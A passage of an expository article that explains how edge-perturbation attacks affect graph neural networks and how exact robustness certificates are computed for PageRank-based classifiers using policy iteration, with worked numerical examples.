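# Certifying graph neural networks against edge changes: personalised PageRank and bilinear programming

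## Graph neural networks, edge attacks and what a certificate proves

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. It computes a prediction for each node, or one for the whole graph, from the nodes' features and the edges between them. Companies and scientists use such networks to detect fraud, sort papers by subject and classify proteins. In some of these settings, outsiders control part of the graph. A fraudster, for instance, can create fake connections to respectable accounts. Adding or deleting a few edges is often enough to change a prediction. A robustness certificate is a proof that a given prediction stays the same under every permitted set of changes to the graph.

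### Node classification and the GCN

Researchers in this field most often study node classification, in which a model predicts the unknown labels in a single graph from the few that are known. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) used citation networks that have since become standard test data. In Cora, the smallest of them, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are 5,429 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of seven classes and has 1,433 features that record the words it contains. Kipf and Welling trained on only twenty labelled papers per class, about 5% of the nodes.

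Their model is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, and with two layers it reads

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right).$$

Here $X$ holds the node features, one row per node, and $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are weight matrices that training adjusts. ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. The graph enters only through $\hat{A}$, the message-passing matrix. To build it, take the adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and add a self-loop at every node. Then divide each entry by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, with the self-loop included in the count:

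$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{(A+I)_{ij}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}}.$$

Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ therefore replaces each node's numbers with a weighted sum of its own numbers and its neighbours'. The GCN does this twice, with a learned transformation before each round and the ReLU in between. This gives each node one score per class, called a logit. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and proofs about predictions can leave the softmax out.

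### What one edge can change

Deleting the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ sets one pair of entries in $\hat{A}$ to zero. It also lowers the degree of both nodes, which changes the weight on every edge they have left. Suppose $u$ has three neighbours, so its degree is 4 counting the self-loop, and one of those neighbours also has degree 4. The edge between them has weight $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 4} = 0.25$. If $u$ loses one of its other edges, that weight rises to $1/\sqrt{3\cdot 4} \approx 0.29$. After two layers, the change can affect every node within two steps of $u$ or $v$, and in classifiers built on personalised PageRank it can affect the whole graph.

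An attacker therefore does not need access to the node whose predicted label they want to change. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), which introduced the Nettack attack, compared direct attacks, which change the target node itself, with "influencer" attacks, which change only other nodes. Direct attacks needed fewer changes, but influencer attacks also worked. In a chapter of the textbook *Graph Neural Networks*, Günnemann reports that with a budget of half the target's degree, Nettack could change the GCN's prediction for almost any node in the citation graph Cora-ML.

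A recent benchmark gives a more conservative estimate of how often the smallest possible attack succeeds. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tuned every network before attacking it and picked fifty correctly classified targets per experiment, deliberately including the nodes with the most neighbours. On Cora, a single change misled the GCN on 26% to 32% of the targets, depending on which of six optimised attacks they used. A crude attack that picks edges by node degree and features misled it on 13%. Earlier studies tended to leave out nodes with many neighbours, which were much harder to attack than nodes with few.

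Those percentages are for evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the graph used for prediction after training, when the network's weights are fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before training, so the weights change too. Poisoning is harder to analyse because each candidate graph requires a new training run. Günnemann describes a poisoning attack that changed 5% of the edges and cut test accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points. The damage came mainly through the weights, since those learned from the poisoned graph performed badly even on the clean one, while those learned from the clean graph lost hardly any accuracy on the poisoned one. The edge certificates of 2019 and 2020 cover evasion; proofs against poisoning came later.

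### The permitted set of graphs

No useful network keeps its predictions under arbitrary rewiring, so any guarantee must state what the attacker may do. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) defines two sets of edges. The fixed edges $\mathcal{E}_f$ are in the original graph and cannot be removed. The attacker can switch the fragile edges $\mathcal{F}$ on or off, whether or not the original graph contains them. A changed graph consists of all the fixed edges plus some subset of the fragile ones. If every existing edge is fixed and every fragile edge is absent from the original graph, the attacker can only add edges. If no edges are fixed and the fragile edges are exactly the existing ones, the attacker can only delete edges.

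Two kinds of limit then narrow the choice. The global budget $B$ caps the number of edge changes in the whole graph, and the local budget $b_v$ caps the changes at node $v$, which in their directed graphs means changes to the edges leaving $v$. Written out, with $\mathcal{E}$ for the original edges, the permitted set is

$$\mathcal{Q} = \left\{\tilde{\mathcal{E}} = \mathcal{E}_f \cup \mathcal{F}_+ \;:\; \mathcal{F}_+ \subseteq \mathcal{F},\;\; |\tilde{\mathcal{E}} \,\triangle\, \mathcal{E}| \le B,\;\; |\tilde{\mathcal{E}}^v \,\triangle\, \mathcal{E}^v| \le b_v \text{ for all } v\right\},$$

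where $\triangle$ collects the edges that are in one set and missing from the other, and the superscript $v$ restricts a set to the edges leaving $v$. Keeping an edge that was there already costs nothing.

Without budgets, each fragile edge doubles the number of possible graphs, so $n$ fragile edges give $2^n$ graphs. Three give 8, ten give 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion. If an attacker could delete any of Cora's 5,429 links, there would be about $10^{1634}$. A global budget reduces the count, but the count still grows quickly as the budget rises. With one deletion allowed, there are 5,430 graphs, including the original, and a computer can check them all. With five allowed, there are about $4 \times 10^{16}$. If the attacker can also add edges between any two papers, a budget of only two changes gives almost seven trillion.

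A global budget alone can also allow the attacker far too many changes. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that the usual budget of 5% of the edges allows 798 changes on Cora-ML, where a node has 5.68 neighbours on average. The attacker can then replace the whole neighbourhood of many nodes, and it is unclear why those nodes should keep their labels. Local budgets prevent this by limiting the changes at each node.

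The number of edits is a proxy for what people care about, which is whether the changed graph still means the same thing. People can judge this for a photograph by looking at it, but they cannot do so for a graph with thousands of nodes, and some of the more refined distances between graphs are intractable to compute. A certificate covers only the permitted set of changes.

### Margins, lower bounds and three verdicts

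For a target node $t$ with predicted class $y$, the margin against a rival class $c$ is the score of $y$ minus the score of $c$. The worst-case margin is the smallest value it takes on any permitted graph:

$$m^*_{y,c}(t) = \min_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{Q}} \left[\,\text{score}_y(t,\tilde{G}) - \text{score}_c(t,\tilde{G})\,\right].$$

If this worst-case margin is positive for every rival class, then $y$ has the highest score on every permitted graph, and the prediction is robust. For example, a node with scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3 for three classes has margins of 0.7 and 1.8 on the original graph. If the attacker can lower them no further than 0.2 and 0.9, the prediction is robust.

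Finding that minimum exactly is usually infeasible, for the reason the counts above suggest. Most certificates instead compute a lower bound on the worst-case margin, because if the bound is positive, the margin must be too. The common way to get a lower bound is a relaxation, which minimises over a larger set that still contains all the real graphs. For example, a relaxation can let each fragile edge take any value between 0 and 1, whereas a real edge is either absent (0) or present (1). The fictitious graphs this adds cannot raise the minimum, so the result is a lower bound.

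Three verdicts are possible for a prediction:

- It is certified if the lower bound is positive for every rival class.
- It is proved vulnerable if someone produces a permitted graph on which a rival class scores higher.
- It is undecided if the lower bound fails for some rival class and nobody has found such a graph.

In the example, a bound of 0.1 against the closest rival would prove the prediction robust. A bound of −0.1 would leave the case undecided, even though the prediction is in fact robust. How often this happens depends on how tight the relaxation is, and much of the later research tries to tighten it while keeping the computation manageable. An exact certificate computes the worst-case margin itself, so it leaves only exact ties undecided, because a negative margin comes with the graph that produces it.

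A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate proves only that the allowed edge changes cannot alter it. If a network ignores the edges altogether, every node's prediction is certified, however inaccurate the network is, so the share of certified nodes means little unless accuracy is reported too.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case margin, because each changed graph it tries has a margin at least as large as the worst-case one. If the bound is negative, the node is vulnerable, but if it stays positive, either the node is robust or the search was too weak to find a successful attack.

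*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) shows that nodes can survive one attack and still be vulnerable to another. The best earlier attack, PRBCD, treats edges as adjustable between 0 and 1 and follows the gradient of a loss. The gradient shows the effect of small changes to single edges, but not how two flips interact. EvA instead works with whole sets of edge flips. It keeps the most damaging sets, recombines them, alters a few entries at random and repeats. This cut accuracy by about 11% more on average than PRBCD did. In a test on single nodes of Cora-ML, with up to ten changes each, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on 2. At least 14 of the nodes that survived PRBCD were therefore vulnerable. The test can't establish whether the other two are safe.

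The same problem had already affected much of the research on defences, which are networks or training methods designed to be harder to fool. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) observed that virtually all defences had been evaluated with non-adaptive attacks, which take no account of the defence in place. They designed specific attacks for each of seven popular defences, covering changes to the graph, the architecture and the training. Under these attacks, most of the defences were no more robust than an undefended network, or only marginally more, so earlier estimates of their robustness had been too optimistic. The team also collected the graphs from its attacks into a test for future defences. *GPromptShield* (2026) still uses this collection, which it counts as about 2,700 graphs. It describes the test as a minimal standard,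 and passing it rules out only some known weaknesses.

Later work was more positive about one defence. Gosch and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which the network trains on freshly attacked graphs, does help when the test nodes are new to the network. They also found that earlier experiments reporting success were flawed because the test graph had been available during training. A model can then achieve perfect robustness by memorising the clean graph and ignoring the attacker's changes. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) reports that adaptive attacks on this newer family of models exposed catastrophic weaknesses in some cases, and that adversarial training with those attacks could be an effective remedy.

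Evaluation habits have only partly changed. *RGDM* (2026), which proposes a new defence, tests it against an attacker who knows of the defence and perturbs its final output graph. But Ngo and colleagues' benchmark excludes attacks built to defeat a particular defence. Its best defence on the citation graphs, GNNGuard, kept the one-change failure rate on Cora to between 6% and 8%, which is encouraging if the attacker doesn't know what the network is running. On another graph, Chameleon, GNNGuard removed every edge, and the attacks' success rate was zero.

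### The first certificates covered features only

The first certificate for graph neural networks covered changes to node features but not to edges. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, considered binary features, such as whether a word occurs in a paper, and let the attacker flip at most $q$ of them at any node and $Q$ in total. They replaced each ReLU with a few linear inequalities and allowed fractional feature values, which gave a linear program whose optimum is a lower bound on the worst-case margin. They could certify only a small share of the nodes for GCNs with ordinary training. Using the bound during training raised that share, in some cases by a factor of four.

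They left changes to the graph structure, which are harder to certify, for future work. While the edges are fixed, $\hat{A}$ is a constant, and averaging over neighbours is linear in the unknowns. Once an attacker can change edges, the entries of $\hat{A}$ also become unknowns, and they multiply the unknown outputs of the previous layer. For the GCN, this leads to a bilinear program, an optimisation problem with products of two variables. Bojchevski and Günnemann, who published the first certificate for edge changes later in 2019, avoided those products by certifying a different kind of classifier.

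## Classifiers whose scores are linear in personalised PageRank

Bojchevski and Günnemann certified classifiers that use the graph only to decide how much each node's score counts towards the prediction for every other node. These weights come from personalised PageRank, a variant of the method Google devised to rank web pages. Each node's score is computed without the edges, so an attacker who can change only edges cannot alter it.

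### Personalised PageRank

A random walker starts at node $t$ of a directed graph. At each step it follows a randomly chosen outgoing edge with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise jumps back to $t$. The personalised PageRank of node $v$, written $\pi(t)_v$, is the share of time the walker spends at $v$ in the long run. Each starting node has its own vector of these shares, which add up to one. Ordinary PageRank gives a single vector for the whole graph, because the walker jumps to a random node instead of back to $t$.

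To compute it, let $A_{ij}=1$ if there is an edge from $i$ to $j$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of out-degrees. Row $i$ of $D^{-1}A$ then holds the probabilities of the walker's next move from $i$, provided that every node has at least one outgoing edge. The long-run shares satisfy

$$\pi(t)^\top = (1-\alpha)\,e_t^\top + \alpha\,\pi(t)^\top D^{-1}A,$$

where $e_t$ has a 1 at position $t$ and zeros elsewhere. Solving for $\pi(t)$ gives

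$$\pi(t)^\top = (1-\alpha)\,e_t^\top\left(I-\alpha D^{-1}A\right)^{-1} = (1-\alpha)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\alpha^k\, e_t^\top (D^{-1}A)^k.$$

The sum splits the walker's time by the number of steps $k$ since the last jump. Each additional step multiplies the weight by $\alpha < 1$, so nodes near $t$ tend to count more than distant ones.

Suppose a graph has four nodes and the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→1, 3→1 and 4→1, and let $\alpha = 0.5$. At each step, a walker jumps back to node 1 with probability one half and otherwise follows a random outgoing edge. The walker has just jumped to node 1 half the time. A quarter of the time it is one step past the jump, split equally between nodes 2 and 3. An eighth of the time it is two steps past the jump and back at node 1, and so on. Node 1 therefore gets $\tfrac12+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{32}+\dots=\tfrac23$, and nodes 2 and 3 get $\tfrac18+\tfrac1{32}+\dots=\tfrac16$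 each. Node 4 gets 0 because no edge leads to it. This gives $\pi(1) = (\tfrac23, \tfrac16, \tfrac16, 0)$.

Stacking these vectors as rows gives the matrix $\Pi = (1-\alpha)(I-\alpha D^{-1}A)^{-1}$. Its rows and columns are easy to mix up. Each row sums to 1, whereas the first column in the example, $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, sums to $\tfrac53$. That column gives node 1's weight in each node's PageRank vector. Bojchevski and Günnemann's general definition puts the starting vector to the right of the inverse, which would pick out a column, but their classifier uses the rows. *Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness on Graphs* (2020), a follow-up on protecting selected edges, also uses the rows.

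### Two opposite meanings of α

Bojchevski and Günnemann use $\alpha$ for the follow probability, the chance that the walker follows an edge, and usually set it to 0.85. They adapted their classifier from *Predict then Propagate* (Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018), which instead defines $\alpha$ as the chance of jumping back and sets it to 0.1 on most graphs, equivalent to a follow probability of 0.9.

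Later work doesn't settle the meaning of $\alpha$. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) restates the certified classifier with $\alpha$ as the chance of jumping back. A conference poster by Bojchevski and Günnemann themselves does the same, but its advice to lower $\alpha$ for more robustness is right only if $\alpha$ is defined as in their paper.

In all the formulas below, $\alpha$ is the probability that the walker follows an edge. Confusing it with the probability of jumping back changes the model drastically. With a follow probability of 0.85, the walker takes 5.7 steps on average between jumps, but with a jump probability of 0.85 it takes only 0.18, and the classifier hardly uses the graph.

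### PPNP: score first, then spread

The classifier in *Predict then Propagate* is called PPNP, for "personalised propagation of neural predictions". It works in two stages. First, a neural network $f_\theta$ looks at the features of one node at a time and gives that node a score for each class:

$$H_{v,:} = f_\theta(X_{v,:}).$$

Each node's final score for a class is then the sum of all nodes' first-stage scores for that class, weighted by PageRank.

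Klicpera and colleagues wanted predictions to draw on more of the graph. A GCN with two layers uses only nodes within two steps, while the average distance between nodes in their four test graphs ranged from 5.3 to 9.3 steps. More layers mean more weights to train. They also tend to make nodes look alike, because after many rounds of averaging a node's result no longer depends on its position in the graph. The jumps back to $t$ prevent this, however many steps the walker takes.

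The simpler use of the graph did not reduce accuracy in the experiments. Across 100 runs per experiment, PPNP averaged 85.3% accuracy on the citation graph Cora-ML, against 83.4% for a carefully tuned GCN, and 75.8% against 75.4% on Citeseer, another citation graph. The exact version ran out of memory on the two larger graphs, but APPNP, which approximates it with ten rounds of averaging, was about one percentage point more accurate than the GCN on each.

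Klicpera and colleagues train both stages together, so the training graph influences the weights $\theta$. In an evasion attack, though, the weights and features are fixed, so $H$ is constant. The scoring network can also learn something useful without the graph. When the team trained it on features alone and added the spreading step only for prediction, accuracy on most of the graphs fell surprisingly little.

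### Why the certificate uses π-PPNP

PPNP's weights are not quite those of a random walker. It uses the same symmetric normalisation as the GCN. In Bojchevski and Günnemann's version, which leaves out the self-loops, the spreading matrix is

$$\Pi^{\text{sym}} = (1-\alpha)\left(I-\alpha D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}\right)^{-1}.$$

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* replaces PPNP's symmetrically normalised propagation matrix with $\Pi$, the matrix of true PageRank vectors, and calls the result π-PPNP. The paper's stated reason is that this makes the model easier to analyse. With symmetric normalisation, the weight of an edge from $i$ to $j$ depends on the degrees of both nodes, so an edit at $j$ also changes weights at $i$. In $D^{-1}A$, row $i$ depends only on the edges leaving $i$, so an attacker who rewires one node leaves the transition probabilities at every other node unchanged. The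 exact certificate for local budgets relies on this independence.

As for what the swap does to the model, Bojchevski and Günnemann note that the two matrices have a similar spectrum, meaning similar eigenvalues. If both use the same adjacency matrix, the eigenvalues are in fact identical, because

$$D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2} = D^{1/2}\left(D^{-1}A\right)D^{-1/2}.$$

Equal eigenvalues do not guarantee equal predictions, however. The same identity gives $\Pi^{\text{sym}}_{tv} = \sqrt{d_t/d_v}\;\Pi_{tv}$, where $d_t$ and $d_v$ are the degrees of nodes $t$ and $v$. The factor $\sqrt{d_t}$ multiplies all of node $t$'s class scores equally, so it does not affect which is largest. The factor $1/\sqrt{d_v}$ can change the prediction because it gives high-degree nodes less weight in PPNP than in π-PPNP.

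Bojchevski and Günnemann report that the two models predict about equally well. *Machine Learning on Graphs in the Presence of Noise and Adversaries*, Bojchevski's 2020 dissertation, reports an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.83 for π-PPNP on Cora-ML. That is a little below the original PPNP's accuracy of 85.3%, but the experiments also differed in $\alpha$ and in training settings, so the gap can't be attributed to the swap. The certificate applies only to π-PPNP and proves nothing about an ordinary PPNP model.

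### The margin is a weighted average

In π-PPNP the final score of node $t$ for class $c$ is $\pi(t)^\top H_{:,c}$. The margin of the predicted class $y$ over a rival class $c$ is therefore

$$m_{y,c}(t) = \pi(t)^\top h, \qquad h = H_{:,y}-H_{:,c}.$$

Each entry of the vector $h$ is one node's own score for class $y$ minus its own score for class $c$, so a positive entry favours $y$. With more than two classes, each rival class $c$ has its own $h$.

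Suppose that in the four-node graph $h = (0.7,\, 2,\, -1,\, -3)$. The margin of node 1 is

$$\tfrac23(0.7) + \tfrac16(2) + \tfrac16(-1) + 0\cdot(-3) \approx 0.633.$$

Node 1 therefore prefers $y$ to $c$. Node 4 has the strongest opinion in the graph, and it favours $c$, but it has no influence on node 1 until an attacker gives the walker a way to reach it. The same calculation for every node gives:

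| Node | Score difference $h$ | PageRank vector | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0) | 0.633 |
| 2 | 2 | (1/3, 7/12, 1/12, 0) | 1.317 |
| 3 | −1 | (1/3, 1/12, 7/12, 0) | −0.183 |
| 4 | −3 | (1/3, 1/12, 1/12, 1/2) | −1.183 |

There is also a way to get all four margins at once, without computing any PageRank vectors. Multiplying out the definition of $\Pi$ shows that they satisfy

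$$m(t) = (1-\alpha)\,h_t + \alpha \cdot \text{(average margin of the nodes that } t \text{ points to)}.$$

For node 1 this is $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times \tfrac12(1.317 - 0.183) \approx 0.633$, as before. On a large graph, solving these equations as one sparse linear system takes much less computation than inverting a matrix.

The margin is linear in the PageRank vector but not in the edges. A single new edge at node $i$ changes the probabilities of all the moves from $i$, and through the inverse it can change every entry of $\pi(t)$. The attacker can change the margin only through $\pi(t)$, since $h$ stays fixed. Finding the worst-case margin therefore means choosing edges so that a random walker spends as much time as possible at nodes that favour the rival class. Mathematicians had already studied such problems for web pages, whose owners want to know which links will raise their rank.

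One rough guarantee follows immediately. The walker spends at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the time at $t$, and the rest of the time can't be worse than standing at the node with the lowest entry in $h$. So on any graph whatsoever,

$$m(t) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h_t + \alpha \min_v h_v.$$

For node 1 this lower bound is $0.35 - 1.5 = -1.15$, which is negative, so it neither certifies the node nor shows that an attack exists. The bound allows for an attacker who can send the walker straight to node 4 and keep it there, but the real attacker may control only a few edges.

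### Label propagation and feature propagation

Two older and simpler methods have the same form, and the certificate covers them with nothing changed except $H$.

Label propagation ignores node features and spreads the known labels along the edges. Row $v$ of $H$ has a 1 in the column of $v$'s class if $v$ is a labelled training node, and contains only zeros otherwise. The method looks for class scores $F$ that stay close to these labels but differ little between neighbours. On an undirected graph, the standard version minimises

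$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert F_i - F_j\rVert^2 + \mu \sum_i d_i\,\lVert F_i - H_i\rVert^2,$$

where a larger $\mu$ gives more importance to the known labels. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each $F_i$ must equal $\alpha$ times the average of its neighbours' scores plus $(1-\alpha)H_i$, with $\alpha = 2/(2+\mu)$. That is the equation the margins satisfied above, and its solution is $F = \Pi H$. A node's score for a class is then the total PageRank that its walker gives to training nodes of that class. If node 2 in the example carries the label $y$, node 4 carries the label $c$ and the others have none, node 1 scores $\tfrac16$ for $y$ and 0 for $c$.

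Feature propagation reverses the order of the two stages in π-PPNP. It first spreads the features, giving $\Pi X$, and then applies a logistic regression with weights $W$. Because both stages are linear, the scores $(\Pi X)W$ equal $\Pi(XW)$, so $H = XW$.

On Cora-ML, Bojchevski gives F1 scores of 0.83 for π-PPNP, 0.82 for feature propagation and 0.73 for label propagation. On that graph, the features matter far more than the extra flexibility of a neural network. Bojchevski's talk *Provably Robust Machine Learning on Graphs* (2021) adds a graph neural network called PushNet to the family.

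### Why a GCN does not fit

A GCN applies a ReLU between two rounds of averaging, so the value a neighbour passes on in the second round depends nonlinearly on the edges used in the first. Suppose the target has a neighbour $v$ that, on its own, would pass on a hidden value of 2. An attacker connects $v$ to a node whose value is −3. With plain averaging, $v$ now has the value $(2-3)/2 = -0.5$, which the ReLU turns into 0. The new edge has removed $v$'s contribution without changing the target's own edges or the weight it gives to $v$. In π-PPNP the same edge would change how often the walker visits each node, but not $v$'s entry in $h$.

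*Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022) proves that the output of a network with ReLUs and more than one round of averaging is not even locally linear in the adjacency matrix. That result alone does not separate a GCN from π-PPNP, because the inverse in $\Pi$ makes π-PPNP nonlinear in the adjacency matrix too. The difference is that the network $f_\theta$ in π-PPNP can contain any number of ReLUs, since they all act before the edges are used, whereas a GCN has a ReLU between two uses of the edges. That ReLU's output depends on the edges, so a constant vector $h$ cannot replace it.

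If the ReLU were removed, a two-layer GCN's scores would be $\hat A^2 X W^{(0)}W^{(1)}$, again a matrix of graph weights times a constant matrix. But those weights would come from exactly two rounds of symmetric averaging, so the PageRank certificate still would not apply unchanged. Bojchevski's talk describes limited applicability as the trade-off for exact guarantees that exploit a model's structure.

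## Exact certificates when each node has its own edit limit

If the attacker faces only local budgets, one can compute the worst-case margin of a π-PPNP prediction exactly, without relaxation. Bojchevski and Günnemann did this by adapting earlier work on how links affect the PageRank of web pages.

### Which links raise a page's rank

In *Maximizing PageRank via outlinks*, De Kerchove, Ninove and Van Dooren (2007) asked how the owner of a set of pages should choose the links that leave them. Their main tool is a value for each page, defined as the expected number of visits that a walker starting there makes to the owner's pages before the next random jump. They proved that if the owner changes only the links on one page, the set's total PageRank rises exactly when the average value of the pages that page links to rises.

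The value of the page a link points to therefore has to be compared with the average value of all the pages the linking page currently links to. Comparing it with the linking page's own value can give the wrong answer. In one of their examples, the owner has three pages with values of 2.63, 2.30 and 1.53. Page 1 links to the other two, whose average is 1.92. Deleting the link to page 3 raises the total PageRank of the three pages from 0.199 to 0.22. Deleting the link to page 2 lowers it to 0.179, because page 2's value is above that average, even though it is below page 1's.

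In personalised PageRank, the target node matters only as the place the walker jumps back to. The test does not depend on that place, so the same test works for every target.

### Edge choices as a Markov decision process

When edges can change at many nodes at once, the best choice at one node depends on the choices at the others. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, in which a controller picks an action in each state of a system. The action sets the probabilities of moving to each possible next state, and each visit to a state earns a reward. A policy specifies one action for every state.

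In the certificate, the states are the nodes, and an action at a node is a permitted set of outgoing edges. The walker follows one of those edges, chosen at random, with probability $\alpha$. The reward for visiting node $v$ is its score difference $h_v$. A policy is then a complete changed graph, and the attacker wants the one with the lowest reward. (Bojchevski and Günnemann reverse the sign of $h$ and maximise, which comes to the same thing.)

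Let $x_i$ be the total reward that a walker starting at $i$ can expect to collect before the next jump. It consists of the reward at $i$ plus whatever follows if the walker takes another step:

$$x_i = h_i + \alpha\,\bar x_i, \qquad \bar x_i = \text{mean of } x_j \text{ over the nodes } j \text{ that } i \text{ points to}.$$

The margins satisfy this equation up to a constant factor, with $m(t) = (1-\alpha)\,x_t$, so lowering a node's margin means lowering its $x$.

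The difficulty is the number of actions, which doubles with every fragile edge at a node.

Csáji, Jungers and Blondel (2009), in *PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection*, avoided this difficulty for the PageRank of a single page. Ishii and Tempo had posed the problem shortly before, using the term "fragile links", but had only an approximate solution. Csáji and colleagues used the fact that a page's PageRank is 1 divided by the average number of steps the walker takes to return to it, so reducing that average raises the PageRank.

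The construction places an extra node in the middle of each fragile link. If the link is on, a walker who reaches the extra node continues to the link's endpoint. If it is off, the walker goes back and picks a link again, which adds no time. Suppose a page has one fixed link, one fragile link that is on, and one that is off. The walker takes the fixed link with probability $\tfrac13 + \tfrac19 + \tfrac1{27} + \dots = \tfrac12$, which is correct for two working links. Each extra node has only two actions, so the size of the problem grows in proportion to the number of links, and linear programming solves it in polynomial time.

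Csáji and colleagues also gave a simpler method called PageRank Iteration. It computes the average number of steps $H(i)$ from each page $i$ to the page of interest, and switches on the link from $i$ to $j$ exactly when $H(i) \ge H(j)+1$. Since $H(i)-1$ is the average number of steps remaining after one step from $i$, this rule again compares a link's endpoint with an average.

Both methods require that each link can be set independently of the others. Csáji and colleagues proved that the problem becomes NP-hard if some pairs of links are mutually exclusive. *A Note on Valid Inequalities for PageRank Optimization with Edge Selection Constraints* (Yang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses integer programming for constrained versions. A global budget also makes the certificate problem NP-hard.

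A certificate needs more than the PageRank of one page, because $h$ can be positive or negative at any node. Fercoq, Akian and colleagues (2010), in *Ergodic Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization*, allowed arbitrary rewards. They kept the pages as states and the link sets as actions, and proved that the problem can still be solved in polynomial time. Although a page has exponentially many link sets, a short list of linear inequalities describes the transition probabilities those sets allow.

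Fercoq and colleagues avoid trying the link sets one by one. For fixed values of $x$, they sort a page's optional links by the value of their endpoints and add them from the highest down until the next one no longer exceeds the average. Optimising PageRank to a given precision then takes about $\log n$ times as long as computing it, where $n$ is the number of pages.

They also found that all the pages one owner controls should link to the same "master page", the one with the highest $x$, wherever they are allowed to. An attacker looks for the lowest $x$ instead, so the most damaging new edge has the same endpoint at every node that can add it.

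### Policy iteration step by step

Fercoq and colleagues could limit the number of links a page ends up with. Bojchevski and Günnemann wanted to limit the number of changes at each node. They used policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. *Policy Iteration is well suited to optimize PageRank* (Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers, 2011) had already argued for policy iteration in the case without budgets.

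With the sign of $h$ as above, the algorithm runs as follows for one pair of classes:

1. Start with any set of fragile edges to flip, for example the empty set. Flipping an edge means deleting it if the original graph has it and adding it otherwise.
2. Build the graph with those edges flipped, and solve the linear system $(I-\alpha D^{-1}A)\,x = h$. This gives $x$ for every node at once.
3. Compute $\bar x_i = (x_i - h_i)/\alpha$ for each node, and give each fragile edge from $i$ to $j$ a score:

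$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} \bar x_i - x_j & \text{if the original graph lacks the edge,}\\ x_j - \bar x_i & \text{if the original graph has it.}\end{cases}$$

4. At each node $v$, select the $b_v$ flips with the highest scores, leaving out any that are zero or negative.
5. If the selected flips are the same as before, stop and return the graph. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the new selection.

A positive score means that the edge, taken alone, should differ from the original graph. The score is positive for adding an edge to a node whose $x$ is below the mean, and for deleting an edge to a node whose $x$ is above it. The scores always refer to flips of the original graph, so a flip from the previous round is kept only if it is selected again. This lets the algorithm change its selection while staying within the budget.

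Step 2 solves a sparse linear system, for which fast solvers exist. Steps 3 and 4 treat each node separately, so they can run in parallel across nodes. Equal scores require a fixed rule for breaking ties, or a node could exceed its budget. Every node must also keep at least one outgoing edge, since otherwise the mean is undefined. Bojchevski and Günnemann ensure this in their experiments by fixing the edges of a spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all the nodes.

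### The four-node graph under attack

Take the graph from before, with edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→1, 3→1 and 4→1, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $h = (0.7,\, 2,\, -1,\, -3)$. The attacker can delete 1→2 and add 1→4, and the other four edges are fixed. If the attacker may make one change, the algorithm goes through these rounds:

| Round | Change in place | Mean $\bar x_1$ | Score for adding 1→4 | Score for deleting 1→2 | Margin of node 1 |
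|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.133 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 1→4 added | −0.422 | 2.333 | 2.667 | 0.244 |
| 3 | 1→2 deleted | −0.867 | 2 | 3 | 0.133 |

In round 1, the solution is $x = (1.267,\, 2.633,\, -0.367,\, -2.367)$. Node 1 points to nodes 2 and 3, whose mean is 1.133. Node 4 is 3.5 below that mean and node 2 is 1.5 above it, so adding 1→4 and removing 1→2 both have positive scores. Only one flip is allowed, and the algorithm adds 1→4, which lowers the margin to 0.244.

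With that edge in place, the mean falls to −0.422. Node 2 now stands out more than node 4, so the algorithm drops the new edge and deletes 1→2 instead, which lowers the margin to 0.133. In round 3 the algorithm selects the same deletion and stops. Since 0.133 is positive, the attacker cannot switch node 1's prediction to class $c$ with one change.

Round 1 adds 1→4, although deleting 1→2 would be better, because the score ignores how many edges the node will have afterwards. The addition scores higher, but it gives node 1 three outgoing edges, so the mean falls by only $3.5/3 \approx 1.17$. The deletion leaves one edge, so the mean falls by 1.5.

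If the attacker may make two changes, the algorithm selects both flips in round 1. Node 1 then points to nodes 3 and 4, and its margin is −0.2. In the next round the two flips score 1 and 4, so the algorithm keeps both and stops. The prediction changes to $c$, and the graph it returns is the attack.

### Why the final graph is the worst one

When the run stops, each unselected flip either scores no higher than any selected flip, or scores zero or less while the budget still has room. This condition has to rule out an improvement from any permitted combination of flips, including those that change the number of edges.

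Consider one node $i$ and keep all the values of $x$ as they are. Let $W$ be the set of flips now in place at $i$, and let $S$ be any other permitted set, which would leave $i$ with $d_S$ outgoing edges and a mean of $\bar x_i(S)$. Then

$$d_S\,\bigl(\bar x_i - \bar x_i(S)\bigr) = \sum_{j \in S} s_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{j \in W} s_{ij}.$$

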